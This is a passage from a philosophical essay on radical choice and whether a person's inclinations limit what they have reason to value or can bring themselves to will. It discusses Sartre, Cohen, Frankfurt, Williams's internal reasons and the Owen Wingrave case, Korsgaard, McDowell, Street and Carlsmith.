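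But the dilemma argument needs only a person who feels two claims and can't get rid of either, not such a rich self. Sartre described such a person, a man who wants revenge for his dead brother and worries about his mother. A bare ability to will wouldn't have these attachments. Cohen regards the dispute as one between two interpretations of what a human agent is, and says that to a large extent each of us must decide which is more accurate. That may be so, but Taylor's interpretation fits this story better than Sartre's.

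Cohen's more promising reply is that people make radical choices only occasionally. They spend most of their lives attached to their ends, and their dilemmas arise from claims they did not choose. The student "does not choose the two ends at all", but he can now choose to reject one of them.

This concedes the conclusion of the dilemma argument. Cohen is fairly open about this. He says that even if the objection succeeds against Sartre, who sometimes writes as if we always choose radically, it doesn't affect a theory on which we do so occasionally. The concession is still large, because if the student inherited both claims, then the values that make his choice serious came from his upbringing and affections, and radical choice only breaks the deadlock.

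It isn't obvious that radical choice can even reject a claim in the way Cohen wants. Rejecting a claim might mean refusing to act on it, or it might mean no longer feeling it as a claim. The student can certainly refuse to act on his mother's claim. But Ullmann-Margalit, in *Opting*, a 1985 essay on decisions that transform a person's life, observes that the option one turns down keeps a "shadow presence". People go on describing and judging their lives partly by what they gave up. If the student goes to England, he will probably think of his mother's claim whenever a letter comes. So he can't simply decide to stop feeling it, even after he has chosen against it. Cohen says that radical choice may mean "rejecting the deepest of convictions", which suggests that he means the second, more ambitious kind of rejection.

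Another question is what makes the decision the student's own. Cohen admits that such a decision feels as if it "came upon us". A critic will say that it is therefore a random event, for which the student is no more responsible than for a sneeze. Cohen answers that it came from the student's will, because it could not have come from anywhere else. He contrasts it with putting on one brown sock and one black one without any intention about the colours. Factors outside Cohen caused the mismatch, whereas nothing outside the student causes a radical choice.

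This argument by elimination leaves open the possibility that the decision came from nowhere. If some undetermined event in the student's brain had tipped him towards England, nothing outside him would have been the cause, but he might still feel that the decision had happened to him. To rule this out, Cohen relies on agent causation, the theory that a person can cause a decision directly, without any earlier event in him causing it. He says he can't give a full defence of that theory and refers readers to others who have tried.

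### The agent with no ends

Frankfurt would not be surprised that Cohen has trouble here. Frankfurt's own argument is about an agent with no fixed ends.

1. To deliberate, a person needs some settled concerns to judge the options by.
2. An agent free of all fixed ends has no settled concerns.
3. So this agent can't deliberate, and whatever it chooses, it chooses arbitrarily.

The agent can't solve the problem by choosing some ends first, since it would have no basis for choosing those either. Frankfurt describes a person with no fixed ends, in words that Cohen quotes, as "vacant of identifiable and stable volitional tendencies". Frankfurt thinks this person would hardly have a will of his own, because we could learn nothing about him from his decisions, even though having no fixed ends might seem to make his will the freest of all.

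The legal and moral philosopher Joseph Raz calls the existentialist who has no fixed nature and creates himself as he goes along "an incoherent dream". He argues that an autonomous personality can develop only against a background of biological and social facts, which fix some of its needs, and that those needs inevitably determine some of its choices. Taylor similarly claims that strong evaluation is essential to human agency. In *Human agents as strong evaluators* (2008), Arto Laitinen explains that a person without any framework of strong evaluations would be in what Taylor calls an identity crisis, though Laitinen thinks the name may mislead.

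Cohen answers Raz with a distinction from Susan Mendus. Developing autonomy requires closeness to the surrounding world, while being autonomous requires distance from it. A child needs parents, a language and many desires before she can question any of them, but it doesn't follow that she still needs them all when she questions them. (Mendus herself doubts that anyone achieves full autonomy.) Cohen's distinction is a fair answer to the part of Raz's argument about development. As for needs, Raz says only that they determine *some* choices. For example, hunger will make the student eat wherever he goes, but it doesn't determine whether he leaves.

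To answer Frankfurt, Cohen has to defend the stronger claim that a person can detach herself from every end at once and still choose. The political philosopher Will Kymlicka holds that we can question any of our ends, but only while we keep others fixed. Cohen replies that this is like cleaning one dirty sponge with another, since the ends we keep may be as biased as those we are examining. We might also reach a different verdict if we examined our ends in a different order. So a completely impartial judgement would require us to stand back from all our ends together. Cohen thinks that our ability to reject any end implies the ability to reject them all.

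Being able to detach from any one inclination doesn't imply being able to detach from all of them at once, just as a climber can let go with either hand or either foot but not with all four together. The argument about the sponges shows at most that complete impartiality requires complete detachment, and Cohen presents it as a reason to hope that complete detachment is possible. Someone without that hope can conclude that people are never completely impartial.

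Cohen also says that an agent without ends would have to plump for or against rationality itself, and with it for or against its own existence as an agent. It has no ground for either choice, and Cohen compares it to Tolstoy's dying Ivan Ilych, who looks at the world as if he had no connection with it. But Cohen says we can assume that it plumps for rationality. Anyone who had plumped the other way would now be insane or dead, so any sane person who went through such a choice must have chosen to be rational. He adds that sane people who could have gone through it but never did would have made the same choice.

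If one accepts his premise, the part about people who went through the choice follows, but the addition doesn't. Everyone who walks away from Russian roulette got an empty chamber, but this doesn't mean that someone who has never played would get one. The argument also doesn't address Frankfurt's doubt that an empty agent could make a decision worth calling its own.

Davenport, who used Frankfurt's ideas in defending Kierkegaard, answers him differently. In *Will as Commitment and Resolve* (2007), he argues that the will can produce new motives beyond the desires a person already has. Someone can take up a new final end because she sees that it is worth caring about, even if none of her earlier desires led her to it. So a person without settled concerns needn't choose arbitrarily. On Davenport's view, Kierkegaard's A, who has plenty of desires but no settled concerns, could still come to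 care about something because it was worth caring about.

This reply answers Frankfurt's argument because it denies that a person can judge her options only by concerns she already has. But it assumes that some values deserve our care whether or not we care about them. Those values would give the choice a basis, so Sartre can't use the reply. Like other realists, Davenport must also explain how a person who doesn't yet care about anything would notice that one thing deserves care more than another.

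### Picking a tin and picking a way of life

Radical choice looks less strange when compared with the shopper who picks one of two identical tins of soup. Ullmann-Margalit quotes Leibniz as saying that "in things which are absolutely indifferent there can be no choice", and in a way she agrees, since she doesn't count picking as choosing. But she and Morgenbesser, in their 1977 paper "Picking and Choosing", see nothing irrational in picking.

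Ben-Menahem (2020), in *Changing one's mind*, describes two further cases from the paper. In one, a person has to open one of two identical-looking doors, only one of which has treasure behind it. The outcomes differ enormously, but she can't tell which door is which, so it is rational for her to pick at random. In the other, a traveller could compare a dozen hotels but finds it more sensible to pick one and save the time. So people may pick because the options are alike, because they can't tell which is better, or because finding out isn't worth the trouble.

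Shoppers often make picking easier by adopting a habit, such as always taking the left-hand tin. Pettigrew, in *Normal Rationality*, a review of Ullmann-Margalit's collected essays, points to a footnote about this in the 1977 paper. An economist who watched the shopper for a year might conclude that she preferred left-hand tins, but he would be wrong, because she adopted the habit because she had no preference. This is a problem for Sartre, who thought that the student could prove he loved his mother enough only by staying with her. If the student picks, his staying is no more evidence of his love than the shopper's habit is of a preference for left-hand tins.

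Cohen cites Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser in support of radical choice, because they say there is no conceptual or empirical evidence against people's ability to pick. But a shopper picking from identical tins of soup wants soup, and in Ullmann-Margalit's example of a bowl of identical sweets, the person who takes one prefers having a sweet to having none. Both have a reason to take something and lack only a reason to take one item rather than another. Frankfurt's empty agent has no reason to take anything, and it is hard to see why it would reach for a tin at all. So our ability to pick is not evidence that an agent with no ends could choose.

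The student is better placed, since he has strong reasons to do one thing or the other. At the end of their paper, Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser suggest that in the deepest and most significant selections people face, "there can only be picking, there being no possibility of a reasoned choice". They offer this as a possibility and don't argue for it at length.

If they mean picking in their own strict sense, the suggestion doesn't describe the student well. The student and the shopper may both lack a reason that settles the matter, but the shopper is indifferent between the tins, while the student is far from indifferent. The shopper won't think again about the tin she left on the shelf, so it doesn't cast the lasting shadow that Ullmann-Margalit later described in *Opting*.

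*Opting* treats such decisions separately. Ullmann-Margalit compares ordinary decision theory to Newton's physics, which works for middle-sized objects but fails for very small and very large ones. Picking is at the small end, where preferences are symmetrical (even if the stakes are high). She puts opting at the large end, where a person knowingly makes an irrevocable decision that will change her core beliefs and desires. Her examples include Edward VIII giving up the throne for the woman he loved and the biblical Ruth following her mother-in-law to Bethlehem. These cases raise Williams's difficulty about judging a choice by standards that the choice will change, and here the person also can't know beforehand what the new standards will be like.

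She leaves open whether anyone can opt reasonably, but she mentions one way to avoid the problem, which is to break a big step into small reversible ones. A professor with an offer from a country she has never visited can arrange to teach there for a term, then bring her family for a year. By the time she decides, the decision may be an ordinary one. The student can't do the same, because joining the Free French for a trial period isn't a realistic option.

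According to Ben-Menahem, Ullmann-Margalit returned to her earlier conclusion about thirty years after the 1977 paper, writing that we make our most fundamental choices "in total freedom and without appeal to reasons". Her argument is close to Tubert's about outlooks. As Ben-Menahem presents it, she treats our basic convictions as the axioms of a deductive system, which nobody can prove within that system.

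Ben-Menahem agrees that people often make their biggest decisions without reasons, but denies that they *have* to. Our convictions are not a deductive system. We can't list them all or say where one ends and the next begins, and we are often wrong about which of them are fundamental. She thinks changing one's values is more like changing a scientific theory, where people start to doubt the principles when they dislike the results. Many people who gave up communism, or life on a kibbutz, came to question the foundations of their ideology only after they saw where those foundations had led.

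This account explains well how people come to leave a way of life, but less about how they choose the next one. A man who is tired of the kibbutz may still not know whether to become a businessman or a monk. The account also works best when the person has other values that the old way of life fails to satisfy. This reliance on other values is not a problem for someone who thinks that inclinations guide our values.

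Many philosophers think there is something wrong with picking when so much is at stake. *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025) includes this in its description of hard cases, in which each option has reasons behind it, the reasons run out, and picking arbitrarily still seems wrong. *Hard Choices and Ultimate Ends* argues that when the options are ultimate ends, one may pick but not plump. If the student tossed a coin, his mother would have good reason to be hurt, even if she had agreed that neither course was better. She might feel that he had treated her as though she mattered no more than a tin of soup. But her complaint would be about how he decided, and it wouldn't show that he had a better reason available.

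### Whether a picked value can bind

A shopper who has put one of two tins in her basket can swap it for the other without doing anything wrong. MacIntyre's objection about authority was, in effect, that someone who adopted a value for no reason could swap it just as freely.

Cohen thinks that what an agent picks has some value for the agent just because the agent picked it. He says that when he does something, he cares how it goes. He is happy if it works and disappointed or ashamed if it doesn't, whereas he can be neutral about things that merely happen to him. He also quotes Korsgaard, who allows that a "heroic existentialist" might commit himself to an end forever without thinking it good, perhaps only because he needs some commitment to have a will at all.

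But caring how my action turns out does not mean that my choice will still bind me tomorrow. The shopper may be annoyed if she drops her tin, but she will happily take the other one. The heroic existentialist can likewise take back his choice, even after saying "forever".

Taylor's dilemma argument applies here too. Suppose the student picked England, and while he is in the camp in Spain he gets a letter saying that his mother is ill. If he is loyal to the Free French only because he picked them, he can cancel that loyalty and go home with a clear conscience. But if the letter leaves him torn, he must by then have some other reason to stay. He may have given his word, or the men around him may depend on him, or he may have grown fond of them.

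Things that people pick sometimes acquire authority in this way. Pettigrew compares the shopper's left-hand habit to the British norm of driving on the left. The left is no better than the right, but once everyone else drives on the left, each driver has an excellent reason to do the same. She has this reason, though, because she doesn't want to crash, and nobody picked that desire. The student's comrades likewise give him a reason to stay only if he already cares about not letting people down.

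Time can do the same without anyone else's help. A boy who wants a football team to support might pick one by sticking a pin in the league table. Forty years later he can't switch to a better team by deciding to, even though he remembers the pin. The pin explains why he supports this team and not another, but his attachment to the team now holds him, and he can no more cancel it than the student can cancel his love for his mother. A defender of radical choice could fairly say that some of our inclinations began in this way, although the boy already wanted a team before he used the pin.

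## Inclination as a limit on what an agent has reason to value

The boy picked his team with a pin, but he had a reason to pick one only because he already wanted a team to support. Hume thought that practical reasoning always depends on some prior want. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he argued that reason alone never gives anyone a goal. Through reason, we learn how ideas are related, as in arithmetic, and we learn facts, including what causes what. Suppose Sartre's student learns that a guide takes people across the Pyrenees on Tuesdays. This will motivate him only if he already wants to reach Spain, or wants something that reaching Spain would bring.

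Hume also thought that reason can't show a passion to be mistaken, because a passion doesn't represent the world as being a certain way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about intentions. Someone who intends to go shopping on Wednesday needn't drop the intention when she notices that she hasn't gone yet, but she would have to drop a belief that she had gone. Hume allowed that we can loosely call a passion unreasonable if it rests on a false belief, or if we choose means that won't work. If the student's brother turned out to be alive in a prison camp, reason could end the student's desire to avenge him. But if the brother really was dead, reason couldn't settle whether the student should want revenge.

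Hume wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". This makes it hard for his followers to explain why ignoring the means to one's end would be irrational. Suppose the student wants to reach England, knows that he must cross Spain, and does nothing about it. If he is being irrational, he is violating a standard that applies to him whether or not he wants to comply with it, and a passion can't be the source of that standard. The encyclopedia points out that a more consistent follower of Hume would give up this standard too, and that the historical Hume may have intended to. But then Hume would have explained only what moves people. Showing that inclinations limit what a person has *reason* to value also requires a theory of reasons, and much of the later debate has been about the one Williams proposed.

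### Williams's internal reasons

Williams's *Internal and External Reasons* (1979) begins with two ways of understanding a sentence such as "the student has a reason to go to England." On the internal reading, the sentence is false unless going would serve some motive the student has, while on the external reading it can be true whatever his motives are. Williams argues that only internal claims about reasons are ever true.

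On the simplest internal theory, a person has a reason to do whatever would satisfy one of his desires. Williams calls this "sub-Humean" because Hume's own view was more complex. He revises it by replacing desires with the agent's whole motivational set, which he calls S, and stresses that nothing in S need be selfish. He also requires that the agent could get from S to the action by reasoning well. In the wording he later preferred, A has a reason to φ (where φ is any action) only if there is a sound deliberative route from A's S to A's φ-ing.

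Williams explains why the route must be sound with the example of a man who wants a gin and tonic and has a bottle of petrol that he thinks is gin. If the man mixes the petrol with tonic and drinks it, we can explain his action by what he wanted and believed. But Williams says that the man only thinks he has a reason to drink it, because a theory of reasons should be concerned with an agent's rationality as well as with explaining what he does. We can describe the man's error either as a desire to drink the bottle's contents, which depends on a false belief, or as a desire for gin together with a false belief that drinking what is in the bottle will satisfy it.

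People can therefore be wrong about their own reasons and can have reasons they don't know about. If a doctor could see the student's mother tomorrow, and the student would fetch the doctor if he knew this, then the student has a reason to fetch the doctor now. Williams adds that the unknown fact must be fairly close to what the agent is doing, or we would say only that he *would* have a reason if he knew it.

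Deliberation can also change S. Williams mentions finding an order in which several desires can all be satisfied, as the student would if he stayed until an aunt could move in with his mother and then left. Someone who wants an entertaining evening may have to decide what would make it entertaining, and a student who wants to be a good son may have to decide what being one involves. Imagination can remove a desire. For example, if the student pictures in enough detail filling in forms in London for three years, he may stop wanting to go. Imagination can also create a desire, and Williams draws no fixed boundary between rational thought and "inspiration and conversion".

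His thesis concerns reasons to act, but it extends naturally to adopting a value, since someone who adopts a value resolves to act and judge in certain ways. The woman with no interest in chess would already have a reason to value it if she loved puzzles and had never noticed that chess is full of them. Even within this limit, then, she can have reason to value a great deal that she doesn't currently want.

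A man might need medicine but consistently say that he has no interest in his health. We would normally say that he has a reason to take it, and Williams thinks this is often because we suspect that at some level he wants to be well. But if he really doesn't, and his indifference rests on no false belief and would survive any amount of deliberation, Williams accepts that he has no reason to take the medicine. Many people will find this consequence of Williams's view hard to believe. His best defense is that we can hardly ever know that someone is like this.

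### Owen Wingrave and the army

In Henry James's story *Owen Wingrave*, Owen's family insists that he join the army as a matter of family pride, because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and Williams supposes that no deliberation from his subjective motivational set (his S) would lead him to enlist. His family would still say he has a reason to enlist, so they must mean this in the external sense. Williams argues against such claims.

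1. If Owen has a reason to enlist, he could enlist for that reason, and it would then help to explain why he did.
2. Only something that motivates Owen can explain what he does intentionally, and an external reason is supposed to exist whatever his motives are.
3. So an external reason could help to explain his enlisting only if he came to believe in it and thereby acquired a new motive.
4. His family's rhetoric might produce that belief, but a defender of external reasons needs Owen to reach it by deliberating correctly.
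5. Correct deliberation starts from motives that Owen already has. If it led from those motives to enlisting, he had an internal reason all along. If it didn't, he had nothing to deliberate from.

Williams concludes that external claims are false, incoherent or misleading ways of saying something else. The family can sensibly call Owen inconsiderate, or say that things would be nicer if he enlisted. But Williams thinks they are bluffing if they imply that he is irrational not to enlist.

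One might reply that every rational person has a general disposition to do what he believes he has reason to do, so Owen would acquire the motive as soon as he acquired the belief. Williams answers that this only postpones the problem, because we still don't know what Owen would believe. If he would believe that correct deliberation would move him to enlist, we are back at step 5.

A realist can reject that explanation and say that Owen would simply believe that his family's tradition counts in favor of enlisting, and that his motives couldn't make this belief true or false. Some realists add, following T. M. Scanlon, that people respond to reasons for belief without a prior desire. A juror can follow the evidence to a guilty verdict she didn't want to reach, so perhaps she can follow reasons for action in the same way. Williams's argument doesn't refute this position. It is a stronger objection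 to the claim that Owen is *irrational*, which requires identifying a mistake in his reasoning, than to the claim that he fails to see something.

Philosophers also disagree about what the argument is. In *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, Stephen Finlay sketches four variants of the standard interpretation, finds weaknesses in each, and proposes his own reading, which he thinks avoids those weaknesses.

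Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't follow that Owen can't choose to be a soldier. Sartre could agree that Owen has no reason to enlist, but add that nobody ever has a reason for a basic value, so Owen is no worse off than his ancestors. Frankfurt's idea of volitional necessity is one answer to the separate question of whether Owen could bring himself to will it.

Sartre might even try to use Williams's theory to support his own view. S includes an agent's projects, so if Owen simply decided to become a soldier, his S would contain a new project that gave him a reason to enlist. But it seems too easy to create a reason for doing something by adopting an end that one had no reason to adopt. Many philosophers therefore interpret the requirement to take the means to our ends as a requirement to either take the means or give up the end. Read this way, the requirement doesn't favor enlisting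 over dropping the plan, and everything else in Owen's S favors dropping it.

### Whether reason could supply the motive

Kant believed that a person who knows by pure reason that something is right has a reason to do it, regardless of what he wants. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)* (1998) presents Williams's theory as a rejection of this claim. But Korsgaard argued in *Skepticism about practical reason* (1986) that neither Hume nor Williams had found an independent argument against Kant's claim.

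Korsgaard distinguishes skepticism about content, the doubt that pure reason tells us anything about what to do, from skepticism about motivation, the doubt that people could be moved by what it told them. She objects that the second doubt always depends on the first. If there were a principle of pure practical reason, such as Kant's requirement to act only on principles one could will everyone to follow, then a person who applied it would be deliberating correctly, and it would move him insofar as he was rational. Step 5 of Williams's argument assumes that correct deliberation never uses such a principle. Kantians deny this, so Williams needs to argue for it separately.

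This objection seems right. A Kantian can even accept Williams's formula that a reason requires a sound route from the agent's motivational set S to the action, and maintain that every rational agent has some sound routes to morality. Williams says that rational processes can produce new motives, and he deliberately leaves it vague which processes count. So the formula can't exclude Kant's principle without a further premise about what makes a route sound.

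Williams replies that anyone who relies heavily on external reasons has the burden of explaining what a "purely rational process" is and how it could lead Owen to a motive unconnected with those he has. Korsgaard's objection doesn't do this. She shows that Williams can't rule out a principle of pure reason, but she needs the rest of her Kantian theory to show that there is one.

The requirement to take the means to our ends seems to bind people whether or not they want to obey it, and Williams appears to accept it. But it gives Kant's followers only weak support, because it requires only coherence. The student who wants to reach England and won't cross Spain can satisfy it by no longer wanting to reach England. Kant's followers need a principle that could determine what he should want.

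Korsgaard's objection, if successful, would give everyone some reasons that don't depend on their inclinations, but it would leave most choices between permissible ways of life unchanged. It might not help the student much, since Kant's ethics seems to permit both of his options. Nor would it help Owen's family, because pure reason presumably has no bearing on the Wingraves' military record.

### Conversion

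John McDowell, in *Might There Be External Reasons?*, disputes step 4 instead, asking why Owen would have to reach the new belief by deliberating. People often come to see what is worth caring about through their upbringing, and an adult who missed out on that upbringing may need something more like a conversion. No argument from his existing motives would have produced that change. But according to McDowell, he may now be seeing the matter correctly, and if so, the reasons existed before he could see them.

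The idea is plausible in cases of taste. A man who hears only noise in jazz may come to hear the music after sharing a room with a trumpeter for a winter. He would probably say that the music had been good all along and he had missed it, though nobody could have argued him into hearing it.

But conversions can go in any direction. Owen's family might get him drunk, or march him about in a uniform until he broke down and loved the regiment, and he would then say that he had been missing something too. *The Nature and Rationality of Conversion* argues that whether a conversion, meaning a change in a person's way of thinking, can be justified depends partly on the mechanism that brings it about. McDowell needs some way to tell a mechanism that helps Owen see what he had missed from one that merely changes him. If the test is what Owen would accept after reflecting on the values he already has,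 the reason looks internal after all. If the test is whether he now sees what is really valuable, McDowell is relying on facts about value that Williams doesn't accept.

McDowell has shown that Williams's argument won't persuade a realist, and has explained how a realist might think people come to know such facts. But this doesn't help Sartre. A convert doesn't choose his new value, since he would say that he had come to recognize it. At most, he chose the circumstances that led to it, such as sharing a room with a trumpeter.

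### No standpoint outside all valuing

The philosopher Sharon Street defends a version of Hume's view that she calls Humean constructivism. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* sets out her idea of the practical point of view, which people have if they regard some things as more worthwhile than others, or as giving them reasons to act. Street thinks facts about what a person has reason to do consist in what follows from that person's own judgments within that point of view. Schwartz and Velasco (2018), in *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism*, similarly say that our practical commitments make normative claims true.

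Suppose a woman judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, and only a plane would get her there in time. According to Street, she then has a reason to take a plane even if she hasn't realized it, because judging that one has reason to do something already involves judging that one has reason to take the necessary means. Judgments can also conflict. In Street's example, a woman judges that she should eat a bowl of chili and that she should live a long and healthy life, but the chili contains nuts, to which she is allergic. Street says the judgment about her life takes priority because it is more deeply hers. It supports many of her other judgments and they support it, while her judgment about the chili has little or no such connection to the others.

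Street's theory starts from judgments about reasons rather than from desires, which makes it easier to understand how the student could dismiss his desire for revenge as beneath him. The desire may be his strongest, but on Street's account it gives him no reason to act if he judges that it gives him none and this judgment fits his others.

Korsgaard is a constructivist too, but she thinks that willing anything at all commits a person to moral principles. Street denies that anything so substantive follows from valuing as such. She accepts that a perfectly coherent Caligula could have conclusive reason to torture people for fun, because his own judgments supported it. Critics regard this as a good reason to reject her theory. Street can reply that real people are very unlikely to have such values, and that the rest of us have excellent reasons to stop anyone who does. These replies reduce the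 practical worry, but they will not satisfy a critic who thinks that Caligula himself has a reason to stop.

Street's view matters to the dispute about radical choice because it implies that no one can choose her values from a standpoint outside all valuing. If Sartre's student set aside everything he cared about and then asked what he should care about, nothing would remain to make any answer correct. Sartre would agree, and say that this is why the student has to invent an answer. Street thinks the student has asked a question without supplying the standards that would give it an answer. He can still ask whether loyalty to his mother is worth keeping, given everything else he values, and that question may well have an answer.

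### Stepping back from a desire

Kantians raise another objection, which sounds much like Sartre's. A self-conscious agent can notice any inclination she has, step back from it and ask whether to act on it. While she is asking, the inclination hasn't settled what she will do. Korsgaard infers that an inclination gives an agent a reason only once she endorses it. If so, it seems that inclinations can't limit what we have reason to value, since we decide which of them give us reasons.

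Williams and Street can accept that people step back from their desires. When the student steps back from his desire for revenge, he might think about what his brother would have wanted, or about whether he admires vengeful men. Those thoughts draw on loyalties and dispositions to evaluate that were already part of his S. He could question these too, but only while relying on other parts of his S. Kymlicka made the same point about ends in general.

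Korsgaard thinks the questioning ends with a principle that the agent accepts simply by being an agent, and Street thinks it ends with the agent's other values. Neither thinks it ends with an unsupported choice. Still, the student could question his loyalty to his mother in light of his patriotism, and then his patriotism in light of that loyalty, without getting closer to a decision. The Humean reply explains how he can assess each inclination, but it doesn't guarantee that these assessments will settle what he should do.

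### What reflection leaves open

Williams doesn't claim that they will. On his account, a person can have reason to do many things that he has stronger reasons not to do. There is a sound route from the student's S to going to England, and another to staying at home. When elements of S conflict irresolubly, Williams says, deliberation includes "considering which one attaches most weight to". This could mean that the student finds out how much each claim already matters to him, or that he gives one of them more weight, as he may have to if he looks and finds no answer.

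Some followers of Hume would have Sartre's student work out which option best serves all his ends together. Decision theory formulates this precisely as maximizing expected utility, a measure that combines how much he prefers each outcome with how likely he thinks it is. But one of its axioms is that his preferences are complete, and he came to Sartre because they weren't. Some theorists avoid this problem by inferring an agent's preferences from what he does. Whichever option the student takes then counts as the one he preferred, which doesn't help him decide.

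The indeterminacy can be worse on Street's theory. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes a hypothetical café customer who judges that she ought to have the soup and not the salad, and also that she ought to have the salad and not the soup. She makes both judgments fully aware that they conflict, rather than hesitating between them. On Street's view, judgments that conflict so directly aren't genuine judgments, so neither creates a reason. The customer then has no reason to choose either dish, which is hard to believe when both are cheap and nourishing.

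The paper argues that her judgment that she ought to eat something doesn't give her a reason for each dish just because either would end her hunger. Suicide would end it too, so by the same principle she would have some reason to kill herself, even if she firmly judged that she had none. The student is less confused than this customer. He thinks he has strong reasons on each side, and he needn't think that he ought, all things considered, to do both. Street can therefore say that he has reasons to stay and reasons to go, though she may not be able to say which are stronger.

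A natural suggestion is that the student should do what he *would* want if he knew all the facts, imagined them vividly and reflected for long enough. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith was attracted to this view, but came to doubt that it gives people a single standard. Many different processes might count as ideal reflection, and they could produce versions of the same person who disagree. The student might become devoted to the Free French if he spent a month with refugees and then read his mother's old letters, but to his mother if he did these things in the opposite order, even though he would have the same information either way.

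Carlsmith thinks a follower of Hume should have expected this, because if knowing some of the facts can't tell you what to want for its own sake, knowing all of them can't either. He considers three ways of picking out the right process of reflection. We might look for one that is best regardless of the person's attitudes, but if we say it should involve empathy or a cool head, we are making value judgments of our own. We might use the process the person actually favors, but they may be torn about that too, or favor one that would lead them badly astray. Or we might use the process they would favor after ideal reflection, but that is circular, and even a brainwashed person would probably approve of having been brainwashed.

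Carlsmith allows that the different idealized versions of a person might all agree in the end, and even if they don't, they may agree about a lot. He doubts that many idealized versions of himself would devote their lives to eating bricks, and if hardly any would, it would be a mistake for him to do so now. Similarly, the student's idealized selves might disagree about whether to leave for England, while nearly all would refuse to inform on the neighbors. How often people's idealized selves would disagree about something important is an empirical question that nobody has a way to test.

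When an agent's inclinations do conflict, Sartre is partly right. The student may have thought of everything that bears on the decision and still have no standard that ranks his options, so if he ranks them, he does so without a criterion. Chang would say that the options may be on a par. But the student's inclinations already give him a reason for each of the two courses and rule out nearly everything else he could do that winter. Sartre thought that the student's love for his mother counted for nothing until he chose to give it weight. The lack of a ranking doesn't support this view, because the student wouldn't be torn unless that love already counted.

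Carlsmith goes further and says that a person could reject his idealized selves even if they all agreed. A friend of his was distressed by the thought that his own ideal self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answered that the friend could refuse to follow such a self and forge his own path. He could, but he was distressed because he already disliked cruelty, so he would be rejecting the villain's values by the standard of his own. Without that dislike, it is hard to see why he would want to reject them.

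## Inclination as a limit on what an agent can bring itself to will

If Williams is right, Owen Wingrave has no reason to enlist. But people do plenty of things they have no reason to do, so he might still be able to make himself do it. Frankfurt thinks people can't adopt just any way of life by deciding to, because each of us cares about some things so much that we can't bring ourselves to make certain choices.

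### Caring, wanting and judging valuable

In *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right* (2004), his Tanner Lectures, Frankfurt distinguishes wanting something from caring about it. Someone who notices a crumb on the table may want to flick it away, but he wouldn't mind at all if the desire disappeared. A person who cares about something wants to go on wanting it. He feels that he has lapsed if he neglects the desire, and he tries to revive it if it starts to fade. Sartre's student cares about his mother in this sense, since he would presumably be alarmed to find himself losing interest in her.

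Caring also differs from judging that something is valuable. Someone may agree that studying Sanskrit is valuable and still reasonably take no interest in it. People can care about something without first finding any special merit in it. Frankfurt says that children seem valuable to their parents because the parents love them, and that this love doesn't ordinarily come from noticing the children's value.

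Frankfurt disagrees with those followers of Hume who think that every desire gives a person at least a weak reason to satisfy it. He imagines unexpectedly having a desire to kill the son he loves. The desire is real, but he denies that it gives him any reason to act on it. It does give him a problem, because he must either identify with the desire, accepting it as his own and giving it some place among his priorities, or treat it as foreign to himself.

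This sounds like a concession to Sartre, whose regress argument depends on the premise that a desire bears on a choice only if the person decides to give it weight. Sakovich (2016), in *The Duty to Truthfulness*, points out that Frankfurt's early accounts made identification depend on an act such as a decision. Sartre could have asked what guided that decision. In his later work, though, Frankfurt requires only that the person be satisfied with the desire on reflection. He says we usually accept our desires so effortlessly that we don't notice doing so. On this view, the regress can end with an inclination that the person accepts without having chosen to.

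### Being unable to will something

Hume wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. Frankfurt agrees that this preference involves no logical mistake, but he thinks that anyone who had it would be crazy. The rest of us couldn't make that choice, even if it took only the press of a button. Frankfurt adds that there would be something wrong even with someone who decided to spare the world but had to think it over first.

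Frankfurt calls this inability volitional necessity. It is neither logical nor physical, since we can easily conceive of pressing the button and have working fingers. It also differs from addiction. An addict may hate his craving for a drug and wish he could refuse it, yet be unable to. Frankfurt says that such a craving coerces him from outside his will, whereas a person under volitional necessity is wholeheartedly behind the care that constrains him. A woman who can't betray her friend, for example, doesn't wish that she could. We can therefore tell the two apart by asking whether the person endorses being unable to do otherwise.

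Frankfurt's best-known case is Martin Luther, who refused to renounce his writings before the emperor in 1521 and supposedly said, "Here I stand. I can do no other." Luther knew how to recant, but Frankfurt argues in "The Importance of What We Care About" that Luther couldn't bring himself to do it and didn't want to overcome this inability. Luther would have refused a pill that made recanting easy.

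The same essay describes a mother who feels tempted to abandon her child and finds that she can't. Frankfurt thinks what stops her is probably how she cares about the child, and about herself as its mother, rather than any thought of duty. She therefore needn't suppose that every mother in her circumstances would be unable to do it. In a later version of the case, the mother concludes after careful thought that adoption would be best, and decides on it. When the moment comes, she can't hand the child over, although she hasn't reconsidered.

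In "Rationality and the Unthinkable", Frankfurt takes a similar case from Anthony Trollope's novel *The Eustace Diamonds*. Lord Fawn wants to get out of his engagement, and a steward claims to have seen his fiancée in another man's arms. Asking the steward what he saw would be sensible, but when the two meet, Lord Fawn finds that he can't bring himself to question a servant about a lady's conduct.

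Luther's judgment and will agree, whereas the later mother and Lord Fawn can't do what they think best, and it is less clear that they endorse their inability. The American philosopher Gary Watson's essay on volitional necessity helps here. As Perring explains in his review of *Agency and Answerability*, a collection of Watson's papers, Watson distinguishes what a person cares about from what she values or endorses as an end, and also from motives that move her whether or not she cares or approves. These can conflict, as they do in the mother, who has endorsed the adoption as an end but whose caring prevents it.

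The mother might go home relieved, thinking that she hadn't realized how much she loved the child. Or she might go home ashamed, still convinced that the child would have been better off elsewhere. Only the relieved mother clearly passes Frankfurt's test, but the ashamed one was just as unable to let go. Frankfurt replied to Watson that people don't always need to evaluate their desires. This reply fits the relieved mother, who may be glad to be as she is without having judged that it is a good way to be. But the ashamed mother's case suggests that a care can stop someone whether or not she endorses being stopped. Her endorsement matters more to whether she should regard the care as having any authority over her.

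### How to live

Frankfurt also thinks people can work out how to live only by starting from what they can't help caring about. In the lectures, he supports this with a regress argument.

1. A thing is important only if it makes an important difference, since everything makes some trivial difference.
2. So to tell whether something is important, a person must already be able to tell which differences are important.
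3. This can't go on for ever, so judgments of importance must finally rest on something other than more judgments of the same kind.
4. The only thing they can rest on is what the person actually cares about.
5. So a person can work out what he should care about only if he already cares about something.

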